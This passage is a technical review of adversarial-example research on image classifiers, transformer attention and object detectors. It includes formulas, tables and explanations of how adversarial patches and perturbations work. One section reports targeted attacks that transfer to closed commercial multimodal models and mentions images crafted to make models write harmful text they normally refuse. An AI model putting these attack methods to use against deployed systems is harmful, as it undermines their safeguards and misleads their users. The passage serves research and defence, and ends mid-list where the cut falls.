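Elimadi used the same kind of small network, again with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but chose in advance which features would be robust. He multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100. Storing 30 features in 20 dimensions still requires some overlap, but much less than storing 100.

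The design makes this outcome likely. With these settings, the attack was roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the attacker could overwrite any of them. Dropping the weak features also adds very little to the reconstruction error. Elimadi chose the four levels because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there. He acknowledges that rebuilding a list of numbers is quite different from classifying images, and that his definition of a non-robust feature is an approximation.

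### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition directly by forcing a network's information through a narrow layer just before the output. A classifier computes the logit for class c as w_c·h, where h is the last layer's input and w_c is a row of that layer's weights. Each row is the direction in h that counts as evidence for its class, so researchers can calculate how much these directions overlap without an autoencoder.

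The experiments started with an artificial task in which each input listed the evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. A linear network compressed the input x into h = Wx, where W is a table of weights, and then computed the logits from h. The correct label can be recalculated after any change to the input, so an attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

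To turn class s into class t, an attacker has to raise the logit of t relative to that of s. A perturbation δ changes the difference between them by (w_t − w_s)·Wδ. For a given L2 length, the best perturbation is therefore proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

If the network stores the evidence for class i along the direction vᵢ, the attacker changes that evidence in proportion to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), even when i is neither s nor t.

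Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, in which the network stores and reads each class in the same direction. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). If class 3 points halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), the best way to turn class 1 into class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead points to (0.71, −0.71), the best attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 for every 1 it takes from class 1 and adds to class 2. The largest change is then to a class that is neither the original label nor the target, which would seem arbitrary to anyone who looked only at the input.

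PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. A close match is expected because the formula gives the gradient of the difference between two logits in a linear network, and PGD follows the gradient of a loss computed from the logits. The formula also explains that gradient in terms of overlaps between classes.

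Removing the compression gives stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone can't explain this drop, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy.

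Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of transformer used here to classify images, with a narrow layer before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's logit and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched automatically. In one attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

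| Dimensions before the output (CIFAR-10, ten classes) | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predicted the side effects of attacks well when the layer was narrow. The same pattern appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. As the number of dimensions the activations used fell from about 29 to about 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Some of this correlation follows from the geometry, because ten logits can't move independently in two dimensions. An attack that moves an image straight from one class towards another has to shift the other eight logits by amounts that depend on the overlaps.

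The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer almost removed the predicted pattern, but the transformers were still nearly as easy to fool, so an attack can succeed without overlaps in the last layer. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, or the attacks may use another weakness. Stevinson and colleagues also use these figures to argue against a different explanation, that narrow layers make networks worse at everything. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50% to 77%, but accuracy under attack barely changed. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary, and that an attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation.

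### Why do the same inputs fool other networks?

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer in their original experiments. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained two networks of different designs on one half and a third network on the other. They made adversarial examples for the first network and tried them on the other two. The table shows how often those two networks answered wrongly.

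| Change to the images | Different design, same training images | Same design, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fooled the first network (about 0.06 per pixel) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 per pixel | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The networks that shared no training images still had a weakness in common, though exploiting it took a larger perturbation. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues later found that attacks transfer between quite different kinds of model, including neural networks and decision trees. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that the perturbations that fool a model span about 25 independent directions, and that two models have many of these directions in common. They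 also constructed cases in which attacks don't transfer, so a model can be vulnerable without sharing its weaknesses with others.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data. Consistent with this, Nakkiran designed perturbations to contain nothing useful, and they hardly transferred. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that attacks transferred better between fake-image detectors that had the same underlying network, or had learned from the same data at an early or late stage of training. The importance of each factor depended on the attack.

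Adversarially trained networks seem to share features too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on such networks fool a wide range of others, and suggests that these examples alter the visible patterns that many networks rely on. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that plain PGD examples transferred between robust classifiers, even ones with different designs, but only weakly between ordinary ones. In 2017, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found less transfer between two robust networks than between two ordinary ones. But in their experiments, adversarial training helped against examples from every source except other adversarially trained networks.

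Attacks may also transfer because of superposition, if networks overlap their features in the same way, even when they store those features in different places. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute the same function but whose internal activations are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But a change designed for one network's activations usually points in an irrelevant direction when applied to the other's. With 512 dimensions, it typically has about 3.5% of its original effect, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

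Gupta and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for some networks also fool others, using ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations added to the input pixels worked on new networks almost as well as on the ones they were made for. Perturbations added to a hidden layer fooled the original networks but rarely the new ones, with occasional exceptions at the first layer.

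Stevinson and colleagues also prove that two of their linear networks have the same best attack if their directions overlap in the same way. The best attack depends only on these overlaps, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together. Training data can make the overlaps similar across networks, because a network tends to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less with each other.

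To test this, they varied which kinds of evidence occurred together in the artificial task and attacked pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights. When the kinds of evidence were independent, each network arranged its directions differently and 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 33% when the evidence came in linked pairs. When all the classes formed a circle in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

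These figures come from the artificial task. In the vision transformers, overlaps were also similar across training runs, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to unrelated classes. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, it reached almost 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the arrangement of the classes varied at random between runs. They suggest that the shared arrangement reflects which classes are hard for a network to tell apart.

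If shared overlaps can cause transfer, an attack that fools several networks may exploit the same interference in all of them without changing real evidence for the target class. The relabelling experiments are better evidence for real features than transfer is. But Gorton and Lewis argue that even those results are compatible with superposition, because an attack that works through interference still activates a combination of useful features, which a new network could learn from.

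### Transfer to large commercial models

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which targeted attacks did not transfer between networks with different designs. By 2026, targeted attacks regularly transferred to commercial models that accept both images and text, even though the attackers had no access to the models' weights. In these tests, the attacker alters a picture so that the model describes it as if it were a different picture. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and described elephants and their surroundings when shown an altered picture of a pizza.

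*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five models: three versions of GPT-5.6, plus Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best earlier method. Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the GPT-5 series more robust than GPT-4.1, but in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) the attack success rate was 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

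These percentages depend on how closely the model's description has to match the target picture. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older attacks had a 0% success rate on all six standard commercial models tested when the similarity threshold was a strict 0.9. An attack that misses this threshold can still make a model misdescribe the picture.

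Other image attacks have transferred poorly between models of this kind. Gupta and colleagues discuss two studies of images altered to make a model write harmful text it would normally refuse to produce. The images worked on the models they were made for but not on others. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such an image affects the language part of a model much like a direct change to its activations, which differ from model to model. In their own experiments, such images did transfer between models whose internal representations of images were closely aligned. Attacks that change what a picture seems to show may transfer more easily because the image-processing parts of different models have learned similar features from similar pictures.

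## Does an attacked image classifier look at a different part of the picture?

Papers on adversarial attacks often show two heat maps side by side. The bright area covers the object before the attack and lies elsewhere afterwards, which makes it seem that the network now relies on a different part of the picture. Most of these maps come from Grad-CAM, which shows the areas that support one chosen class. The bright area can therefore move because the network processes the picture differently, or only because the researchers drew the second map for a different class.

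### How Grad-CAM draws a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer. Each of this layer's many channels is a coarse grid that records how strongly the layer responds to one learned pattern at each position. The grid has 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16, an older image classifier, and 8 by 8 in Inception v3.

To draw a map for class c, Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class's logit, y_c, with respect to every cell of every channel. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each channel, which gives the channel one weight:

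α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j).

Here A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k in cell (i, j). The weight measures how much channel k counts towards class c. The value of the map in each cell is

max(0, Σ α_k A_k(i, j)), summed over all channels k.

Replacing negative values with zero leaves only the evidence in favour of the class. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and colours it. The highest value usually gets the brightest colour, no matter how high it is.

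After this layer, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 average each channel over all its cells, then compute each logit as a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. The weights α_k therefore depend only on the class, not on the picture.

Suppose such a network has a grid of 2 by 2 cells and two channels. The dog channel has an activation of 4.0 in the top left cell, the cat channel has 3.6 in the bottom right, and all other cells are 0. If each class's logit is the average of its own channel, "dog" scores 1.0 and "cat" scores 0.9. An attack lowers the dog activation to 3.6 and raises the cat activation to 4.0, so the network predicts "cat". The map for "dog" still highlights the top left, and the map for "cat" still highlights the bottom right. But the map for the predicted class has changed from one highlighting the top left to one highlighting the bottom right.

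The position of the bright spot doesn't affect this network's answer. If the cat activation moved to the bottom left, the bright spot on the "cat" map would move with it, but the average and the logit would stay the same.

### How far do the maps move?

In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018) measured the movement on 38,245 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. They attacked each photograph with a single FGSM-like step towards the class with the lowest probability, and counted the attack as successful if the network's answer changed. To measure the overlap, they kept the brightest cells of the maps from before and after the attack, then divided the number of cells kept in both maps by the number kept in at least one. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected from picking both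 sets of cells at random.

| Cells kept, out of 64 | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

An overlap of 0.393 means the two maps shared about 2.8 of their five brightest cells, and 0.574 means about 3.6. Successful attacks therefore moved the map further than failed ones, but rarely to an entirely new place.

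Wu and colleagues treat the map as showing what supports the network's most confident answer. A successful attack changes that answer, so the maps from before and after belong to different classes, and this switch alone may explain some of the gap between the columns. Failed attacks avoid this problem because the class stayed the same. They still replaced more than a quarter of the five brightest cells, so the perturbation did change the pattern of activations. A comparison with random noise of the same size would be needed to tell whether this effect is specific to adversarial perturbations.

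Wu and colleagues report consistent results with LIME, another explanation method, which hides parts of a picture and records how the score for a class changes. But LIME also explains one class at a time.

The maps moved further with each round of the attack. The overlap for successful attacks fell from 0.451 after one round to 0.277 after two and 0.209 after three. Wu and colleagues don't state how many cells they used here, so these figures aren't comparable with the table. The success rate rose from 74.1% to 96.8% and then only to 98.1%, so in the third round the maps kept moving on pictures that the network mostly already got wrong. By then the pictures were visibly different from the originals, which may explain part of the shift. Among the 1.9% of pictures that kept their label after three rounds, the overlap had fallen to 0.547, so a map can change considerably even when the answer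 doesn't. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (2022) also describes maps that shift further as the budget grows, in four networks including Inception v3.

Wu and colleagues give two failure rates for the first round, 25.9% in one table and 17.2% in another. Only 25.9% adds up to 100% with the success rate. The 17.2% is probably a copying error, because it is also the paper's failure rate for a smaller group of pictures. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overlaps.

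Wu and colleagues also found that the map of the original picture weakly predicted whether the attack would succeed. They compared each original map with a box around the object. The average overlap was 0.647 for pictures on which the attack later succeeded and 0.701 for the others. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 pictures with an overlap below 0.5, compared with about 72.5% of the rest. A network that depends on the background may well be easier to fool, but small or partly hidden objects could also both reduce the overlap and make the network easier to fool. Wu and colleagues also link poor maps to low confidence, but their figures make this an unlikely explanation. Among the pictures with an overlap below 0.5, the network's average confidence was higher when the attack succeeded (0.89) than when it failed (0.79).

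Their overall explanation is that a successful perturbation misleads the network by distracting and scattering its attention. But Inception v3 doesn't use the map to classify the image. The map and the logits come from the same activations, so one change to those activations can alter both. Inception v3 also averages the last layer's activations over all cells, so moving activations from one cell to another in that layer wouldn't change any logit.

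### What happens when the class stays the same?

Many published examples fit the simpler explanation, that the map changes because the label changes. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, fooled Inception v3 by shifting pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. They drew maps with class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. When they made the network label a photograph of a bicycle as a goldfish, a dog or a cat, the map marked a different region each time, although most of the pixel shifts were on the bicycle.

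In another example from Xiao and colleagues, the map for a photograph labelled "cinema" covered a building and its tower. Three different attacks changed the label to "missile", and each time the map covered only the tower. They then tried the attacked pictures on an adversarially trained version of the network. Two of the attacks failed, so the label was "cinema" and the map covered the building again. The third still produced "missile", and its map stayed on the tower. The tower is the part of the picture most like a missile, so a map for "missile" might have marked it before the attack too. Drawing that map on the original photograph would show whether it did.

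*Heat and Blur* (2020) shows three attacked pictures whose heat maps resemble objects of the wrong class, even though that class is very different from the original one. The paper interprets this as the network shifting its attention from the main features of the real object to more peripheral ones. The same check would help here. If the perturbation created these shapes, a heat map for the wrong class on the unaltered picture should lack them.

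Selvaraju and colleagues did keep the class fixed. They attacked a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat. They present this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to attacks. It also suggests that the last convolutional layer still held evidence for both animals, in the right places, even though the network's answer was wrong. But this is a single photograph, and a map scaled to its own maximum doesn't show how much weaker the evidence has become.

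Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, drew maps for both the correct and the wrong class, before and after attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With PGD, the Grad-CAM map for the correct class became strongly distorted. The map for the wrong class moved close to where the correct class's map had been, so the map for the predicted class stayed in roughly the same region. This suggests that the network still relied on much the same part of the picture after the PGD attack, but used it to support a different class.

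Kotyan and Vargas also tested an attack that changes a few pixels strongly. The map for the correct class barely changed, but the map for the wrong class shifted towards or away from the altered pixels. They judged all of these results by eye and give no overlap figures. CIFAR-10 pictures are also small, and the object often fills most of the frame, so a map has little room to shift.

The map can move even when the class stays fixed, as the failed attacks in Wu's experiment show. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023) altered only the border of a photograph of a church. A border one pixel wide didn't change the label and barely changed the map, but a five-pixel border changed both. With still wider borders, the wrong label stayed the same but the map kept changing. None of these studies measured how much of the map's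 movement in a successful attack remains when the class is held fixed.

Even when the class is held fixed, a map doesn't measure what caused a prediction. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) draws every map for the attacker's target class, including maps for attacks that failed. The maps for failed attacks mark regions that support the target class, but not strongly enough for the model to predict it. The paper uses its maps as illustrations and states that they don't establish what caused the prediction.

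### Does the map mark what the attacker changed?

Patch attacks allow a direct check, because the researchers know exactly which region causes the error.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, designed patches that people hardly notice. Each patch covered 84 by 84 pixels, about 14% of the picture, and the attack made four networks label more than 99% of the test photographs "toaster". Several defences look for a patch at the brightest part of the saliency map, so Dutta and Zhang checked whether the peak of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the patch. The peak lay outside the patch in 53.7% of cases for ResNet-50, 81.3% for Swin Transformer Base, a vision transformer, and 70.1% on average over the four networks.

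A point chosen at random would lie outside the patch 86% of the time, so the peaks fell inside more often than expected by chance, especially for ResNet-50. But Dutta and Zhang had chosen each patch's position partly because the map for the correct class was bright there, so some peaks would have fallen inside even without an attack. They also don't state which class they drew the later maps for. Whichever class it was, the brightest point usually lay outside the patch that caused the error. One likely reason is that a cell in the last layer combines information from a large area of the picture, so it can respond to a patch some distance away.

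The map doesn't always focus on a visible patch either. Alrasheedi and Zhong compared their border attack with a visible patch and a visible frame on three photographs. In two, the map focused on the patch or frame. In the third, the attacks changed the map, but it did not focus on the altered area.

In a recent attack, *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers even less of the photograph, about 2%, with thin coloured rectangles. The attack uses only the probabilities that the model returns, and it fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of 500 photographs. In the paper's example maps, the bright area often moves away from the original object. However, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues drew the map after the attack for the new label and didn't measure the shift, so the examples don't show whether it comes from the rectangles or from the change in class.

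### Does the map depend on the model?

A saliency map can look convincing even if it barely depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, which should change any map that explains what the network has learned. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

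Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation result by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. Adebayo and colleagues compare maps of this kind to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

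Other methods failed in a way that is harder to spot. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the object's outline appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Judging such maps by eye is therefore risky. A bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network's layers, even though the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with that of the original map almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

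Kotyan and Vargas used guided backpropagation for their pixel-level maps, which showed PGD spreading the saliency around the object. Those maps deserve less weight than their Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM passed the tests, but on one measure of visual similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to models that both locate and name objects.

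Passing these tests means that a map depends on the trained network. It doesn't mean that the answer depends on the region the map marks. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a more direct test of reliance, in which they covered one patch of a picture at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both put the regions in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. Three older methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM was better, but it gives only a rough idea of which regions matter. (Covering a patch is an imperfect test too, since it creates an unusual picture.)

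A Grad-CAM map can suggest that an attacked classifier relies on a different region of the picture, but only an intervention can confirm it. Researchers could restore the original pixels in the region that the map highlights only after the attack, check whether the correct answer returns, and then do the same with other regions of equal size. If restoring the highlighted region brought back the correct answer more often, that would be evidence that the classifier relied on that region for its wrong answer.

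## Can an attack aim at a model's attention directly?

Most attacks target a model's answer, and any change in its saliency map or attention weights is a side effect, but an attacker can also target either one directly. A saliency map only describes how a classifier reached its answer, so changing it matters only if the answer changes too. Attention weights are part of the computation, so changing them could itself cause an error. But an attacker controls only the input, and the pixels that change the attention weights also change everything else the model computes from the image.

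### Aiming at a saliency map

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on the saliency maps of convolutional networks, which it calls attention heat maps. Instead of Grad-CAM, the paper uses a method that starts from the score of one class and works back through the layers to the pixels, dividing the score among the neurons that contributed to it. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the map and changes the pixels in small steps, as PGD does with the loss.

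Chen and colleagues tried several objectives. One shrinks the map for the correct class, where the size S of a map is the sum of its absolute values. Another scales the map to its own maximum and makes it as different as possible from the original map, so it targets only the position of the bright areas. The most successful objective compares the correct class with the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. The attack makes

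log S(correct class) − log S(runner-up)

as small as possible. The final version, Attack on Attention, also raises the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The table shows how often images made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled four other networks. No colour value could change by more than about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual limit.

| What the attack aimed at | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | NASNet-Large |
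|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss only (PGD) | 67.8% | 54.2% | 38.7% | 28.4% |
| Size of the correct class's map | 66.8% | 57.2% | 43.9% | 33.0% |
| Position of the bright areas | 67.1% | 56.5% | 45.4% | 31.0% |
| Difference in size from the runner-up's map | 50.2% | 49.8% | 34.1% | 21.7% |
| Ratio of the two sizes (the formula above) | 74.9% | 64.2% | 50.1% | 36.3% |
| Ratio and cross-entropy loss | 78.7% | 64.9% | 53.3% | 41.0% |

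Every version fooled ResNet-50 itself almost every time, even the one that aimed only to move the bright areas. But an attack that moves the map a long way also has to disturb the activations that produce the label, so this result doesn't show that the position of the bright areas determines the label.

Chen and colleagues argue that the attack transfers because different networks produce similar maps for the same picture, so disrupting one network's map should disrupt the others' too. They illustrate this similarity with three pictures but don't measure it. The table only partly supports their explanation, because the objective based on the difference in size also targets the maps but transferred worse than PGD to all seven networks they tested. They suggest that a ratio works better because the size of the maps varies a lot between networks. The result is also compatible with the view that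 attacks transfer because networks share features, since networks that have learned the same features would tend to produce similar maps.

DAmageNet is a published test collection of all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, altered to attack VGG-19. All 13 ordinary networks tested mislabelled more than 85% of the images, and five adversarially trained networks mislabelled more than 70%.

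### Queries, keys and values

A transformer's attention weights come from a calculation called dot-product attention. In each attention layer, three learned tables of weights turn every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The matching score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their length d:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d.

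The softmax turns token i's scores into the attention weights aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂ and so on. The layer's output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares:

oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + aᵢ₃v₃ + …

The queries and keys determine how much one token draws on another, and the values determine what it receives. A layer normally does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads", each with its own tables of weights.

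A standard vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 tiles. It adds one class token, which gathers evidence for the label, making 197 tokens in total. If a token has equal scores with all of them, it draws on each for 1/197 of its update, or 0.5%. The softmax is exponential, so a moderate rise in one score has a large effect. Raising it by 5 gives that token a share of

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 196) = 43%,

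and raising it by 8 gives it 94%. The other 196 tokens then share the remaining 6%, so hardly anything from the rest of the picture gets through.

An attacker who controls one tile may be able to do this to many tokens at once, because the tile has only one key in each head and every other token's score with the tile depends on that key.

### Why ordinary attacks make little use of attention

A perturbation can change a layer's output by changing the attention weights, so that tokens draw on different parts of the picture, or by changing the values the tokens receive. By the product rule, the gradient is the sum of one term for each. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, compared the two terms in trained vision transformers and found that the term for the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller. A gradient-based attack therefore works mainly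 through the values, almost as if the attention weights were constant.

The softmax causes this because its slope is shallow both when the scores are equal and when one token already has nearly all the weight. With 197 equal scores, for example, raising one by 0.1 increases its share only from 0.51% to 0.56%. The share rises steeply between these two extremes, but an attack that uses only the slope at its current position gets little sign of that.

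The factor of 20 is typical of the early and middle layers. When Lovisotto and colleagues averaged over 100 images, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights grew towards the end of the network. In the last layer of the two smallest models of ViT, the original design, it was almost half the size of the part through the values. It mostly stayed smaller in DeiT, a version of ViT with improved training. The DeiT models also resisted ordinary patch attacks better, which fits the idea that these attacks do more damage when more of the gradient passes through the attention weights.

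### Drawing attention to a patch

Lovisotto and colleagues' remedy, Attention-Fool, adds a loss term computed from the matching scores before the softmax. For one head, the term is the average score between all the queries and the key of the attacker's patch. Raising this average moves the key towards the queries, and the gradient doesn't vanish because it doesn't pass through the softmax.

Nobody knows in advance which heads and layers are easiest to influence, so the attack combines all of them with a smooth version of the maximum, which lets it concentrate on the most promising ones. It also rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, so that heads with large scores don't dominate. Without this step, the attack fails almost completely. A variant raises only the score between the class token and the patch.

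Lovisotto and colleagues tested when a single key can receive most of the attention. They used random tokens whose entries had a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 1, and multiplied each token by −w to get its query and by w to get its key. The attacker could change every entry of one token by up to ε, and succeeded if that token received 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries. The attack needed a smaller change when the weights w were larger, the tokens had more dimensions, or μ was further from zero.

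All three conditions follow from the size of the dot product. Lowering every entry of the attacked token by ε raises its score with an average query by

√d · w² · μ · ε.

With 64 dimensions and w and μ both equal to 1, a change of 1 per entry raises the score by 8, which is enough to get 94% of the attention if the scores were equal before. If w is 2, a change of 0.25 is enough. A large mean μ also puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, far away, so all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key. One move can then bring a key closer to all of them. When queries and keys are mixed together, moving a key towards some queries takes it away from others.

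Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Their queries and keys have many dimensions, and the inputs to attention usually aren't centred on zero. Training also makes the weights much larger. In the first layer of ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, the combined query and key weights can stretch an input by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The patch covered one tile in the top left corner, which is 0.5% of the picture at the standard size and 0.17% for models that take 384 by 384 pixels. The table shows the share of photographs that each model still classified correctly. Both attacks used PGD with momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps. The last column shows the results with the term for the class token added.

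| Model | No patch | Patch aimed at the label | Patch aimed at the label and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (no attention weights) | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-T (smallest) | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

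A patch can therefore reduce a vision transformer's accuracy to 0%, but the smallest model fell to 0% even without the attention term. The term helped most on the larger ViT models and made little difference on the larger DeiT ones. Its effect on ViT-B was clearer without momentum, where it lowered accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. Moving the patch to the centre reduced ResNet-50's accuracy further, to 31.1%, but hardly changed the results for the transformers. This is plausible because a token in the corner can influence the class token as directly as one in the middle.

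The attention term was much less useful when the patch had to produce one particular wrong label. On ViT-B it raised the success rate only from 42.7% to 43.6%, and in attacks without momentum the term lowered the rate from 30.0% to 19.5%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two parts of the loss need a different balance in this case. Another possible reason is that drawing attention to a patch mainly keeps the model from using the rest of the picture. That is enough to make the model miss the right answer, but to produce a chosen answer the patch must also supply suitable values.

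At about the same time, Yonggan Fu and colleagues developed a similar attack called Patch-Fool. It places its patch on a tile that already draws a lot of attention, then raises the patch's attention weights after the softmax, where the gradient is small. Lovisotto and colleagues tested Patch-Fool's loss with the patch fixed in the corner. ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy, higher than its accuracy against a patch that didn't target attention. The test left out Patch-Fool's choice of position, so it doesn't measure the full attack.

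### Corrupting attention in object detectors

An object detector has to find every object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. The detection transformer, DETR, starts with a convolutional network that turns the picture into a grid of features, each of which becomes a token. An encoder with six attention layers mixes information between the tokens, and a decoder turns the result into boxes and labels. Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how many objects the detector finds and how accurate its labels and boxes are.

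Lovisotto and colleagues attacked the object detector DETR with a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture. They raised the patch's attention scores only in the first encoder layer. They tested the attack on 100 photographs, ignoring any predicted box that mostly overlapped the patch.

| What the patch aimed at | mAP, DETR with ResNet-50 | mAP, DETR with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.0 | 54.4 |
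| Detector's output | 34.9 | 31.8 |
| Output and attention | 21.0 | 2.1 |
| Attention only | 29.5 | 2.1 |

With ResNet-101, attacking attention alone made the detector miss almost everything, even though the attack never used the detector's output. The advantage was smaller with ResNet-50 and disappeared with a smaller patch.

An attack can target a model's attention without a visible patch. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) spread an imperceptible perturbation over the whole picture, with a budget of 8/255 and only ten steps of PGD. They first ran the detector on the original picture and noted which tokens lay inside the boxes it found. For these tokens, they recorded the matching scores in the last encoder layer and calculated a corrupted version of them. The attack then changed the pixels to bring the real scores as close as possible to the corrupted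 ones, with no terms for boxes or labels in its objective.

They tried four kinds of corruption, which change a token's scores in different ways:

- Dispersion makes all the scores equal, so the token receives the average of all the values in the picture.
- Re-ranking reverses the order, so the token draws least on what it drew on most.
- Permutation shuffles the scores among the tokens at random.
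- Peak suppression moves the highest score to the token that had the lowest, and sets all the others to the minimum.

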